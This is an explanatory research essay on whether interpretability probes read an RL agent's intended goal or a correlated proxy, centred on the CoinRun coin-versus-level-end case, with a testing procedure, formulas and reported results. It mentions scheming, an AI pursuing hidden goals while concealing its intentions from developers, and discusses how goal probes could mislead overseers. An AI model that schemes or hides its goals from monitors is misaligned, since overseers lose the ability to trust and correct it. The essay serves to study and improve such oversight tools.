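# Testing whether a probe reads an agent's goal or a feature that came with it

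## What is a goal probe, and why is its reading ambiguous?

A goal probe is a small model trained to use the numbers inside an AI agent's neural network to predict what the agent is heading for. It is a tool from interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. AI safety researchers adopted it because an agent that behaves well in familiar conditions may behave quite differently in new ones, and they want to predict how. The probe's reading is ambiguous whenever the object that earned the agent its reward was always in the same place, because correctly predicting the object then also means correctly predicting the place.

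### The agent and the coin

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current image of a video game, and takes an action, such as a jump. The environment then returns a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's network to make actions followed by more reward more likely. The resulting rule for turning observations into actions is the agent's policy. Many agents have an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimate to judge the actor's choices.

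In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent of this kind on CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. A program generates the levels with varying obstacles, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. But in the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

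The coin is the intended target, which the designers rewarded the agent for reaching. The end of the level is a proxy, a feature that accompanied the target in training. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies easily, because a proxy may rest on simpler features than the target or give feedback more often.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put the situation formally. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the target:

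$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here θ is the level, π a policy, R the reward for the target, R̃ an imagined reward for the proxy, and V the total reward a policy can expect, with later reward counting for less. In a CoinRun training level, the quickest way to the wall is also the quickest way to the coin, so an agent that ignores the coin and runs for the wall loses no reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that follows the proxy everywhere can still count as good enough when the target and proxy reward different behavior in some levels, provided the share of those levels is no larger than the shortfall from the best possible score that training tolerates. They do not prove that training will find such a policy.

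Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended target, as the CoinRun agent mostly did once the coin was moved. In an ordinary capability failure, the agent instead gets stuck or falls into a pit. Langosco and colleagues make the difference precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. In the first, τ comes from an agent that optimises some reward function, and averaging over a prior on reward functions gives the probability p_agt(τ). In the second, τ comes from an arbitrary policy, a "device", and averaging over a prior on devices gives p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new conditions is low while p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). They concede that useful priors are hard to write down and that the sums soon become intractable. The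 definition also covers only the agent's behaviour, not what the network computes.

### The probe

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes one input. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one layer of an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. That layer produces 32,768 activations for a single image of the maze.

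A probe is a classifier or regression model that takes activations as input and predicts some property that the researcher has chosen. In the linear case it computes

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are the weights and the constant that the probe learns. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026), on models that control robots, sets out the usual procedure. The researchers run the trained model through a number of episodes, store its activations at every step, attach to each step the correct value of the property, and fit w and b on one part of the data. They then score the probe on the rest. The agent's own weights do not change at any point.

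The datasets used to train and test probes can be large. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. It used about 107,000 steps from 3,000 episodes for training, and about 26,000 steps from another 1,000 episodes on separate levels for testing. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used a goal probe in the strict sense, the "Next-Target" probe, which has to output 1 on the square where the agent will put its next box and 0 on every other square. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a network on records of behaviour in a grid world that did not explicitly include the subgoals behind it, yet linear probes could read those subgoals from the network's deeper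 layers.

### Why the coin's position and the level's end are one label

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for the coin. For each recorded step i she stores the activations h_i and writes down the coin's horizontal position c_i. She then picks the w and b that make the squared error as small as possible:

$$L(w,b) = \sum_i (w \cdot h_i + b - c_i)^2$$

Suppose a colleague wants a probe for the end of the level and records the end's position as e_i. In every training level c_i equals e_i, so the two sums are identical and both researchers fit the same probe. (If the coin is always one column before the wall, the probes differ only in the constant b.) One researcher will call it a coin probe and the other an end-of-level probe, and its accuracy cannot show which name is right. Testing on fresh levels does not help if the same program generated them, because the coin is at the end there too,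 and neither does using more data of the same kind or a more powerful probe.

A probe could score perfectly on a network that tracks the coin wherever it appears, one that tracks only the wall, or one that tracks both. If the network tracks both, the probe can learn any weighted average of the two positions. For example, when the coin and wall are both at column 60, three tenths of the coin's position plus seven tenths of the wall's is still 60.

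The example is ambiguous in two ways. The agent's training does not settle whether the agent goes for the coin or the wall. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity", where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not outside it. The probe's training also does not settle whether the probe reads the coin or the wall, so the probe may read the one the agent is not pursuing. An agent that runs for the wall may still process the coin's pixels, and the probe may read those. An agent that goes for the coin also needs some representation of walls for jumping, and the probe may read that.

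### What the network contains, what it uses, what it pursues

Even a probe that certainly read the coin would answer only one of three questions that people tend to run together.

Probing shows what information the activations contain. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations, but a network may carry "leftover" information from earlier processing that its later computation never uses. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes between the availability of information and its causal use, and treats the distinction as well established.

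*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) illustrates how a probe can recover information that a model doesn't need for its task. It describes language models trained on a control version of a task, in which a linguistic property such as tense could not help. Probes still recovered the property about as well as they did from models trained on a version where it could help. The same could easily be true of the coin. Its location enters the network with the screen image and may persist through several layers without affecting the agent's jumps.

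To find out what the agent uses, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the safety organisation FAR.AI, described an example on the podcast AXRP (2025). Researchers used probes to read a Sokoban agent's planned route many steps ahead. When they wrote a different route into the same activations, the agent followed it.

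Even if an agent uses the information a probe reads, such as a coin's position, the coin may not be its goal. An agent that avoids coins needs to know where they are as much as one that collects them. *High level interpretability*, a research post on detecting objectives inside maze-solving agents, acknowledges that its method cannot tell "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese".

Whether an agent is pursuing a goal depends on the definition of pursuit, and definitions differ. Langosco and colleagues go by which reward the behaviour appears to optimise. *High level interpretability* defines an objective as the criterion by which an agent's internal mechanism selects actions that lead to the target outcome, and counts a thermostat's temperature setting as one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a stricter definition, under which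 a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A CoinRun agent could meet the behavioural definition for "reach the wall" even if nothing inside it predicts outcomes.

### Why anyone wants the answer

Observers cannot watch an agent in every situation, so they need to look inside it. Mini and colleagues study goals for this reason, arguing that behavioural tests can mislead and that knowing a system's goals should help to predict what it will do in contexts nobody has tried. Improving the agent in other respects does not remove the need to know its goals. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. A better world model makes the agent less likely to make mistakes, but if the reward model is wrong, it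 also makes the agent better at achieving the wrong goal.

Garriga-Alonso is concerned about scheming, by which he means an AI system pursuing internalised goals while hiding its intentions from developers or users. He wants to learn how a network represents its goals, first in a Sokoban agent with 1.29 million parameters and eventually in large language models. He told AXRP that he had become less sure of this approach because scheming might need only a short chain of reasoning, not the elaborate planning he had hoped to detect.

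The coin example shows a problem for an overseer who relies on a goal probe. Throughout training, the probe would output "coin" and the agent would collect the coin every time. If both had actually learned to track the wall, the error would become visible only after the conditions had changed, when the overseer most needed a correct reading.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Some writers doubt that there is an inner goal for a probe to find. The labels used in this dispute come from *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), which criticises one argument for expecting scheming. The argument, taken from a report by Joe Carlsmith, is that very many possible goals would lead a system to scheme and relatively few would not, so training will probably produce a schemer. This assumes that each possible goal is about equally likely. Belrose and Pope reject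 that assumption in general, but they consider a fallback from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would allow equal odds only for variables that are explanatorily fundamental, meaning that they explain the others. Counting goals might then be legitimate if goals are fundamental and behaviour follows from them.

Goal realism is their name for the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental in this way. They associate it with a picture in which an AI system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving whatever the slot contains, so changing the slot's contents would redirect the whole system. On the opposing view, goal reductionism, "goal-talk is just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior". On this view, the system learns a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may or may not find it convenient to describe these as a goal.

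Belrose and Pope hold the reductionist view, partly because a separable goal slot would be inefficient. The network would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case another goal needed it. They also argue that even an explicit inner objective might not describe the system's behaviour. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If the planner has an enormous number of plans to choose from, they expect it to select plans with mistakenly low scores, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than clever schemes to prevent lawsuits.

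Another of Belrose and Pope's reasons resembles the coin problem. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots, since most such dots around it are flies. Fodor thought there had to be a fact of the matter, and concluded that natural selection could not explain it. Belrose and Pope answer that no inner goal has such precise content, and that selection only has to produce behaviour that works in the situations the animal is likely to meet. They add that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would also change in some possible scenario. A reductionist can therefore distinguish an agent that goes for coins from one that goes for walls by what each would do if the coin were elsewhere.

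Opponents of the realist view gave it that label, but Ngo and colleagues state a similar position in their own terms. Their example is PlaNet, an agent that generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and scores the results with a learned reward model. They count any robust representations of desirable outcomes in that reward model as goals. They think a network without such separate parts could still represent outcomes and plans implicitly, but they say it is an important open question how much existing networks do so.

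A commenter on the essay accepts much of the case against counting but objects to its treatment of goals. The commenter argues that a reductionist need not reduce goals to behaviour and could instead reduce them to some mechanism inside the system. The commenter adds that training a network as a whole does not guarantee that it will lack separate parts, since evolution shaped organisms as wholes and they turned out very modular. The commenter also likens the essay's position to behaviourism, which psychologists abandoned, but allows that the overall point is probably mostly true of language models, though false of humans. Belrose later explained that the section on goal realism was "an argument in the alternative", meaning that anyone who already rejects the assumption of equal odds can reject the counting argument without taking a side on goals. Garriga-Alonso takes an intermediate view.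 He thinks it highly likely that trained networks are not single coherent agents and contain mechanisms like a simple preference for moving right, but he expects the Sokoban agent to have one main goal because its training selected for that so strongly.

Probes matter here because Belrose and Pope also argue that goal realism is unfalsifiable, and a probe might offer a way to test it. If a network has a distinct internal state that is about the coin, a probe that found it in training should keep tracking the coin when the coin moves away from the wall. Roughly this hope motivated *High level interpretability*, which argues that an objective has to include information about the target's current location, so searching for that information in the parts of the network that select actions might reveal the objective. The post reports that the method "somewhat works" when the maze contains an unfamiliar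 object. A reductionist can reply that any agent able to reach a moved coin must process the coin's position somewhere, whether or not it has an inner goal.

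## How does a test separate the target from the proxy?

A researcher can test whether a goal probe reads the position of the coin or the end of the level by fitting it on levels where the two coincide, then running it unchanged on levels where they don't. If the coin is at column 20 and the wall at the end of the level is at column 60, the probe's predicted column cannot match both.

People who probe language models for truth ran into the same difficulty. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how probes trained to tell true statements from false ones failed on changes as simple as negation. It quotes an earlier suspicion that such probes "may be identifying not truth, but other features that correlate with truth". The study therefore prioritizes its own probes' performance on unfamiliar kinds of data over their scores on familiar data.

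### The procedure

1. Fit the probe in the usual way on non-distinguishing levels, using the activations of one layer and, as the label, the position that the coin and the end share.
2. Check its accuracy on further non-distinguishing levels. If it fails here, there is no point in going on.
3. Freeze the probe, so that nothing in the later steps can change its weights.
4. Run the same agent on distinguishing levels and feed its activations to the frozen probe.
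5. Compare each reading with the coin's position and with the end's position.
6. Record where the agent went, and compare that with the reading.

The raw-observation baseline goes through the same steps. It is a probe of the same kind and size, but its input is the screen image instead of the activations.

Successive steps of one level look almost alike, so each level has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can get a test example right by memorising its neighbour. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) applies this rule to language-model agents that either ask the user a question or act at once, keeping both requests in each matched pair on the same side of the split. The study also refits its probes five times on shuffled labels and requires the average score to be at chance. A higher score would mean that information about the answers was leaking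 into the test.

The choice of steps also matters. If only part of the level is on screen, a network without memory can't access the rest, so the researcher should score steps at which the coin and the end of the level are both visible. Late in a level, the agent is close to the place it is heading for, so a probe that reads the agent's position would look better than it is.

Comparing the reading with the agent's behaviour requires more than a moved coin. If the coin lies on the ground along the way, an agent that runs for the wall will pick it up anyway. The formal definition from Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows for this. They count a level as distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than an amount C short of the best possible score on the target:

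$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \not\subseteq \arg\text{-}C\text{-}\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the set of policies that come within C of the best. They call such levels "possibly" distinguishing because another policy, equally good for the proxy, might collect the coin by luck. This doesn't affect the probe's reading, since columns 20 and 60 are different numbers whichever route the agent takes. For the behavioural comparison, the researcher has to either place the coin off the agent's natural path or estimate how often an agent would hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated this in CoinRun by measuring how often an agent would run into an invisible coin.

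The record of behaviour also needs a category for agents that reach neither the target nor the proxy. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put maze agents in front of two objects and ran 100 episodes for each pair. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

In a toy game, anyone who can build distinguishing levels can watch the agent on those levels or train it on them, so she doesn't need a probe. The test checks whether probes fitted this way deserve any trust before people rely on them for systems where nobody can build the distinguishing cases in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume for their own training method that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they have identified them. They acknowledge that other assumptions may be necessary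 if every level accessible before deployment is non-distinguishing.

### The target weight

The target weight w is the share of the reading that follows the target:

$$\text{reading} = w \times \text{target} + (1-w) \times \text{proxy}$$

Solving for w gives

$$w = \frac{\text{reading} - \text{proxy}}{\text{target} - \text{proxy}}$$

In an invented example, the coin is at column 20, the level ends at column 60, and the probe's reading is 56. Then w = (56 − 60)/(20 − 60) = 0.1, so the reading is a weighted average with a weight of 0.1 on the coin's position and 0.9 on the level's end. A reading of 20 would give w = 1, and a reading of 60 would give w = 0.

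One level is not enough to estimate w, especially if the coin has moved only a little. With the coin at 58 and the end at 60, an error of a single column in the reading changes w by a half. It is better to fit one value to many levels. Write r for the reading, c for the coin's position and e for the end's position. The least-squares estimate is

$$w = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - e_i)(c_i - e_i)}{\sum_i (c_i - e_i)^2}$$

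which gives more influence to levels where the two are far apart. Noise can push the estimate slightly below 0 or above 1.

An average can hide how the probe behaves. If w is 0.5, the probe's output may fall halfway between the coin and the end on every level, which means the probe mixes two signals. Or the probe may read the coin on half the levels and the end on the other half. Then something about the level determines which signal the probe reads, and that is worth identifying. Plotting the value for each level distinguishes the two cases.

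A target weight of 0.1 means that the coin accounts for a tenth of the probe's reading, so it doesn't predict that the agent will go for the coin on 10% of levels. A more useful test is whether the agent heads for the coin more often on levels where the reading lies closer to the coin.

### Why the weight is not yet a fact about goals

A small calculation shows why w = 0.1 doesn't imply that the agent mostly cares about the end of the level.

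Suppose a layer of the network encodes the coin's position along one direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations that grows or shrinks as the coin moves. It encodes the end's position along another direction, at right angles. Let u and v be these directions, each of length 1, and let a and b be the strengths of the two signals, the amounts by which the activations change when the coin or the end moves by one column. Measure both positions from their average in training, so that the probe needs no constant. The activations are then

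$$h = a\,c\,u + b\,e\,v$$

Since w now stands for the target weight, let p be the probe's list of weights, with components p_u and p_v along the two directions. Its reading is

$$p \cdot h = a\,p_u\,c + b\,p_v\,e$$

On non-distinguishing levels c equals e, so the probe is perfect whenever

$$a\,p_u + b\,p_v = 1$$

This equation has two unknowns, so infinitely many probes satisfy it. One reads only the coin (p_u = 1/a, p_v = 0), and another reads only the end (p_u = 0, p_v = 1/b).

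The fitting method has to choose among them. Researchers usually add a small penalty on large weights, which favours the perfect probe with the smallest sum of squared weights. Ordinary gradient descent that starts from zero arrives at the same probe without any penalty. It is

$$p_u = \frac{a}{a^2+b^2}, \qquad p_v = \frac{b}{a^2+b^2}$$

Putting these values into the reading gives

$$p \cdot h = \frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}\,c + \frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}\,e$$

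so the target weight is

$$w = \frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

With a = 1 and b = 3, w is 1/10, and the probe's reading for a coin at 20 and an end at 60 is 56, as in the invented example. But this network encodes the coin's position perfectly, so a probe with p_u = 1 and p_v = 0 would read column 20 without error. The end dominates the fitted probe's reading only because a stronger signal produces the right output with smaller weights. The end's signal is three times as strong as the coin's, and squaring makes it count nine times as much in the reading.

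This calculation doesn't include what the agent does. The part of the network that picks actions could put a large weight on the faint coin signal and none on the strong signal from the end. The agent would then go to the coin wherever it was, but the probe would still give w = 0.1. If the signal strengths were swapped, the probe would give w = 0.9, even though the agent might run past the coin to the wall.

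In practice, probes can also rely on features that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into many separate features, then ranked them by how much a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer substantially more often than removing the same number of random features or of features that only the probe used. Changing the features that only the probe used changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour.

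The target weight can change even when the agent stays the same. If each direction is a single neuron and the researcher rescales every neuron to have the same spread before fitting, as is common, the two signals become equally strong and w rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Two target weights are therefore comparable only if the researcher prepared the activations the same way for both. Overlap between the directions also changes the weight. With a cosine of 0.5 between them, the original strengths of 1 and 3 give a target weight of about 0.19.

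So w measures which of two signals is more prominent in a layer, given how a particular fitting method weighs them. Prominence may well be related to what the agent pursues, but we need experiments, not algebra, to determine whether it is.

### The agent's own training leaves its goal open

The agent, like the probe, learned from levels where several solutions were equally good. Lemma 1 in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is a formal result about this situation. The paper is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but the lemma applies to goals in general.

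In the lemma, an agent is a rule that gives a policy for every distribution of situations. Levels with the coin at the end would be one distribution, and levels with the coin anywhere would be another. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal on each of them. Let U be the training objective, such as reaching the coin, and Ũ an alternative, such as reaching the wall. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. Ũ substantially diverges from U if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U.

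The lemma then assumes that training may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions, and that those distributions are ambiguous between U and some substantially divergent Ũ. It follows that training may output an agent that misgeneralizes its goal.

The proof uses an agent that is optimal for reaching the wall on every distribution, inside and outside training. In training, every policy that is optimal for the wall is also optimal for the coin, so this agent gets a perfect score and training may produce it. On a distribution where the goals diverge, it still reaches the wall competently but does very badly at collecting coins. The proof does not require that every policy optimal for the coin in training also be optimal for the wall there, so the non-distinguishing levels of Abdel Sadek and colleagues would be enough.

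The first assumption, that developers cannot rule out any agent with a perfect training score, already contains most of the conclusion, because those agents include the bad ones. Real training algorithms find some solutions far more easily than others. The lemma shows that misgeneralization is possible but doesn't give its probability. It also covers only agents that are exactly optimal in training, which few trained networks are. The theorem from Abdel Sadek and colleagues is closer to practice because it allows for approximately optimal agents. It also gives a minimum size for the failure. If a share β of the levels in deployment is distinguishing, the policy in their theorem falls more than βC short of the best possible score in deployment.

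Brown and Young try to model which goals training produces. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, so the goal always had both features. They then had the agents choose between pairs of other objects. The choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour.

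To explain the choices, Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 parameters to 298 agents. In the model, training on a goal raises the value of each of its features at a rate that depends on how salient the feature is. Consider the simplest case, with two features of salience a and b, no spillover between features, and no values at the start. An object that has only the first feature then gets a share of the goal's value equal to

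$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

This is the same expression as the target weight, but here a and b stand for how readily training makes the agent value each feature, whereas in the probe calculation they stood for how strongly one layer encodes each feature. The agent could therefore mainly value one feature while the probe mainly reads the other. Brown and Young also found that training on one feature can change how much an agent values another, which the simple case leaves out. Their model fitted better when it allowed for this.

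### Four ways to combine the agent and the probe

The researcher can choose the agent's training levels and the probe's training levels separately. Either set can be non-distinguishing, or it can be mixed, meaning that the coin is away from the end in some levels.

| Agent trained on | Probe fitted on | What the combination can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-distinguishing levels | Non-distinguishing levels | Which feature dominates the activations of an agent whose training left its goal open |
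| Non-distinguishing levels | Mixed levels | Whether that agent's network contains the coin's position at all |
| Mixed levels | Non-distinguishing levels | Whether the probe follows the coin in an agent that had a reason to learn to follow it |
| Mixed levels | Mixed levels | How accurately a probe can read the coin from a network that needs its position |

The probe's training levels strongly affect the result. On mixed levels the coin and the end have different positions, so the researcher must choose one as the label. In the calculation above, a probe trained with the coin as its label must satisfy a p_u = 1 and b p_v = 0. If there is no noise, it therefore reads the coin exactly, with a target weight of 1, even when the coin signal is faint, as long as the signal exists. A probe fitted on mixed levels thus tests whether the information is present. Researchers can test which feature dominates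 by fitting the probe on non-distinguishing levels.

In the main test, both the agent and the probe are trained on levels that don't distinguish the target from the proxy. An overseer who has only ordinary training data is in this situation. The result is hard to interpret alone, but results from the other combinations of training levels help to interpret it.

Suppose the target weight is 0.1. If a probe fitted on mixed levels can accurately read the coin's position from the same agent, the network represents that position, but the signal for the end of the level is stronger. If that probe also fails, the network may have discarded the coin's position, or the probe may be too simple to find it. Testing the same kind of probe on an agent trained on mixed levels helps to decide between these explanations, because that agent has to use the coin's position. If the probe, again fitted on mixed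 levels, fails there too, it is probably too simple.

An agent trained on mixed levels is also a check on the method. Such an agent lost reward in training whenever it ignored a coin away from the end. If it reliably goes for the coin but a probe fitted on non-distinguishing levels still follows the end, the target weight is a poor guide to what agents pursue. A complete test needs such an agent among its comparison agents.

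#### Does a network keep the feature it doesn't favour?

The best evidence on whether a network contains both features comes from image classifiers. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on pictures in which two features, such as shape and colour, always went together, so either one was enough to identify the class. They then froze the networks and fitted linear decoders (another name for probes) on pictures where shape, colour and texture varied independently. In the table's terms, they trained the networks on non-distinguishing data and the probes on data that separates the features.

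One of the two features was always substantially easier to decode than the other. When shape and colour went together, decoders recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. They recovered shape better than texture when those two went together. In some layers, decoders recovered the harder feature less well than they did from an untrained network, even though that feature predicted the class perfectly, so training had partly suppressed it. A CoinRun agent could lose some of its information about the coin in the same way.

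The dominant feature was the one that decoders could already read best from the untrained network. So when one feature dominates a reading, the cause may be the network's architecture rather than anything the network learned to pursue. The ranking also varies between systems, since colour dominated shape in these classifiers but shape usually dominated colour in Brown and Young's maze agents.

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a network strings of ones and zeros with one feature that was easy to compute and another that was difficult. Decoders could recover the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could recover the difficult one reliably only when the network was using it. If this carries over to agents, finding a difficult feature in the activations would be some evidence that the agent uses it, while finding an easy one would be almost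 none. A coin's position on the screen is probably an easy feature.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports more encouraging results for classifiers that seem to rely on a spurious feature, such as the background of a photograph, and do badly when the background is misleading. These networks had still learned the features that matter, in some cases even when no training example separated them from the spurious ones. The problem was largely that the final layer gave the spurious features too much weight, and refitting only that layer corrected much of it.

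A classifier's final layer is a linear readout of the activations beneath it. Training it on data in which the features coincide is like fitting a goal probe on non-distinguishing levels, and refitting it is like fitting a probe on mixed levels. These classifiers therefore seem to be real examples of the network with a = 1 and b = 3, where the target is available but the readout relies more on the proxy. I am less certain how much of the target survives, given the suppression that Hermann and Lampinen measured. They used small synthetic pictures, while the later study also included large networks trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, which may explain part of the disagreement.

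The proxy can also become harder to recover during training. *Complexity Matters* (2024) refitted the last layer of a network twice, once to recover the feature that matters and once to recover the spurious one. When the spurious correlation was strong, the spurious feature stayed easy to recover even after long training. When the correlation was weaker, the spurious feature became harder to recover as the network learned the other one. Researchers who describe training as "mixed" should therefore state the proportion, because an agent that saw the coin away from the end in 2% of levels may have very different internal representations from one that saw it there in half of them.

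Refitting a probe on mixed data does not always make it read only the target. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) report that refitting on medical data can improve accuracy on the worst-affected groups but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. A researcher who fits a coin probe on mixed levels should therefore measure the probe's target weight on new distinguishing levels rather than assume the weight is 1.

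### Checks on the result

#### Has the probe broken down?

The formula for w gives a number for any reading, even a meaningless one. Suppose the probe fails on the distinguishing levels and always outputs 50, the average position in its training data. With the coin at 20 and the end at 60, w is 0.25, which could be mistaken for a real result.

To detect this, the researcher needs levels in which the coin and the end both vary, and vary independently. She can then fit

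$$\text{reading} = k_1 \times \text{coin} + k_2 \times \text{end} + k_0$$

without forcing the first two coefficients to add up to 1. For a working probe they should come close to 1 in total, with k₀ near zero. For a probe stuck at 50, k₁ and k₂ are both zero. In a maze, where positions have two coordinates, breakdown is easier to see, because a reading can fall far from the line between the cheese and the corner. A reading near neither location, and not on the line between them, means that the probe has broken down, and its target weight should not count for either side.

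The data used to fit the probe needs to vary too. If the corner with the cheese were at the same spot in every training image, a probe could reach perfect accuracy by always predicting that spot, without using the activations. On levels that separate the target from the proxy, it would then consistently appear to follow the proxy.

The agent can also stop acting competently. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues could calculate their comparison between an agent and a "device". The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for one that led competently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that got stuck after the starting point had moved. In larger games, the researcher can instead keep a separate count of the levels in which the agent dies, gets stuck or wanders, because they provide no evidence about which location it was heading for.

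#### Is the change due to novelty?

Distinguishing levels are also unfamiliar. The agent has never seen a coin in the middle of a level or an end wall without a coin beside it, and that alone may make its activations unusual. The researcher can check for this with a control shift, which changes the levels without separating the target from the proxy. For example, the levels might have new backgrounds, or be longer than any in training with the coin still at the end. If the probe's readings become as erratic there as they do on distinguishing levels, the cause is probably novelty.

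A longer level tests whether the probe works at positions beyond its training range. If no training level ran past column 60 and the new ones end at 80, a working probe should give about 80. Another useful control leaves the coin at the end and puts an unfamiliar object, such as a gem, in the middle. If the reading moves towards the gem, that would suggest the probe responds to anything unusual in the middle of a level, which could be mistaken for tracking the coin when the coin is in the middle.

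#### Did the researcher choose the result?

A researcher has to decide which layer of the network to probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chooses its layer by cross-validated score, which means fitting the probe on part of the data and scoring it on the rest, with a different part held out each time. For a goal probe, the researcher can do this on non-distinguishing levels, where the coin is at the end, so the choice of layer cannot favour the coin or the end.

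The problem arises if she computes the target weight for every layer on distinguishing levels and reports the highest. Suppose a network has 20 layers, the true weight is 0.1 in each, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.19 on average, nearly double the true value. The same thing happens if she tries many directions within one layer and keeps the one that follows the coin best.

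A researcher can reasonably search for the layer where the coin is most prominent, but she needs distinguishing levels to do it, because a layer dominated by the end of the level scores just as well on non-distinguishing ones. She therefore has to divide her distinguishing levels into two sets. She can use one set as freely as she likes to find the layer or direction, but she must keep the other for a single final scoring.

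## What happened when the coin was moved in CoinRun?

When researchers moved the coin away from the end of the level, the CoinRun agent mostly ran past it and continued to the end. In a further test, the agent's critic assigned the highest value to the wall at the end, while its actor kept moving right even when that took it away from the wall. "The end of the level" therefore combined at least two proxies, the wall and moving right, which moving the coin alone could not separate.

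### The game and the test

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well trained agents handle unfamiliar levels. A level ends when the agent collects the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

The moved-coin experiment first appeared in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), an early version of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the wall, then ran it on levels with the coin in random places the agent could reach.

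The agent's network receives one screen image at a time and has no memory. It begins with a stack of convolutional layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image. The actor and the critic each have their own layers on top of this stack, so a probe on the shared layers would read activations that both use.

Koch and colleagues found that the agent generally ignored the moved coin, although it sometimes ran into it by accident. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin in the middle of the level, and their agent also typically ignored it and went to the end. Both groups found that agents did better when the coin's position had varied in training.

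### How often would an indifferent agent hit the coin?

Langosco and colleagues estimated how many coins an indifferent agent would collect by making the coin invisible. The agent can't react to a coin it can't see, so it touches one only by accident. When the coin was visible, the trained agent missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin's pixels changed what the agent did in at least some levels.

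A weak attraction to coins would reduce the misses, but so might a reaction to any unusual object in the middle of a level, if it changed the timing of a jump. The result therefore does not show that the agent was seeking the coin. Swapping the coin for a gem, as in the control for probes, would help distinguish these explanations.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a different baseline, a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. Their paper promotes their company's own training algorithm, but the agent in this comparison was an ordinary one, trained as in the original experiment. It collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the simple program collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points may come only from its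 skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

If the random mover was run on as many levels as the trained agent, the difference is more than ten times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the comparison can't identify the cause, because the trained agent can respond to the coin and is also much better at staying alive. An agent that survives longer passes more coins and should hit more of them even if coins don't affect how it moves.

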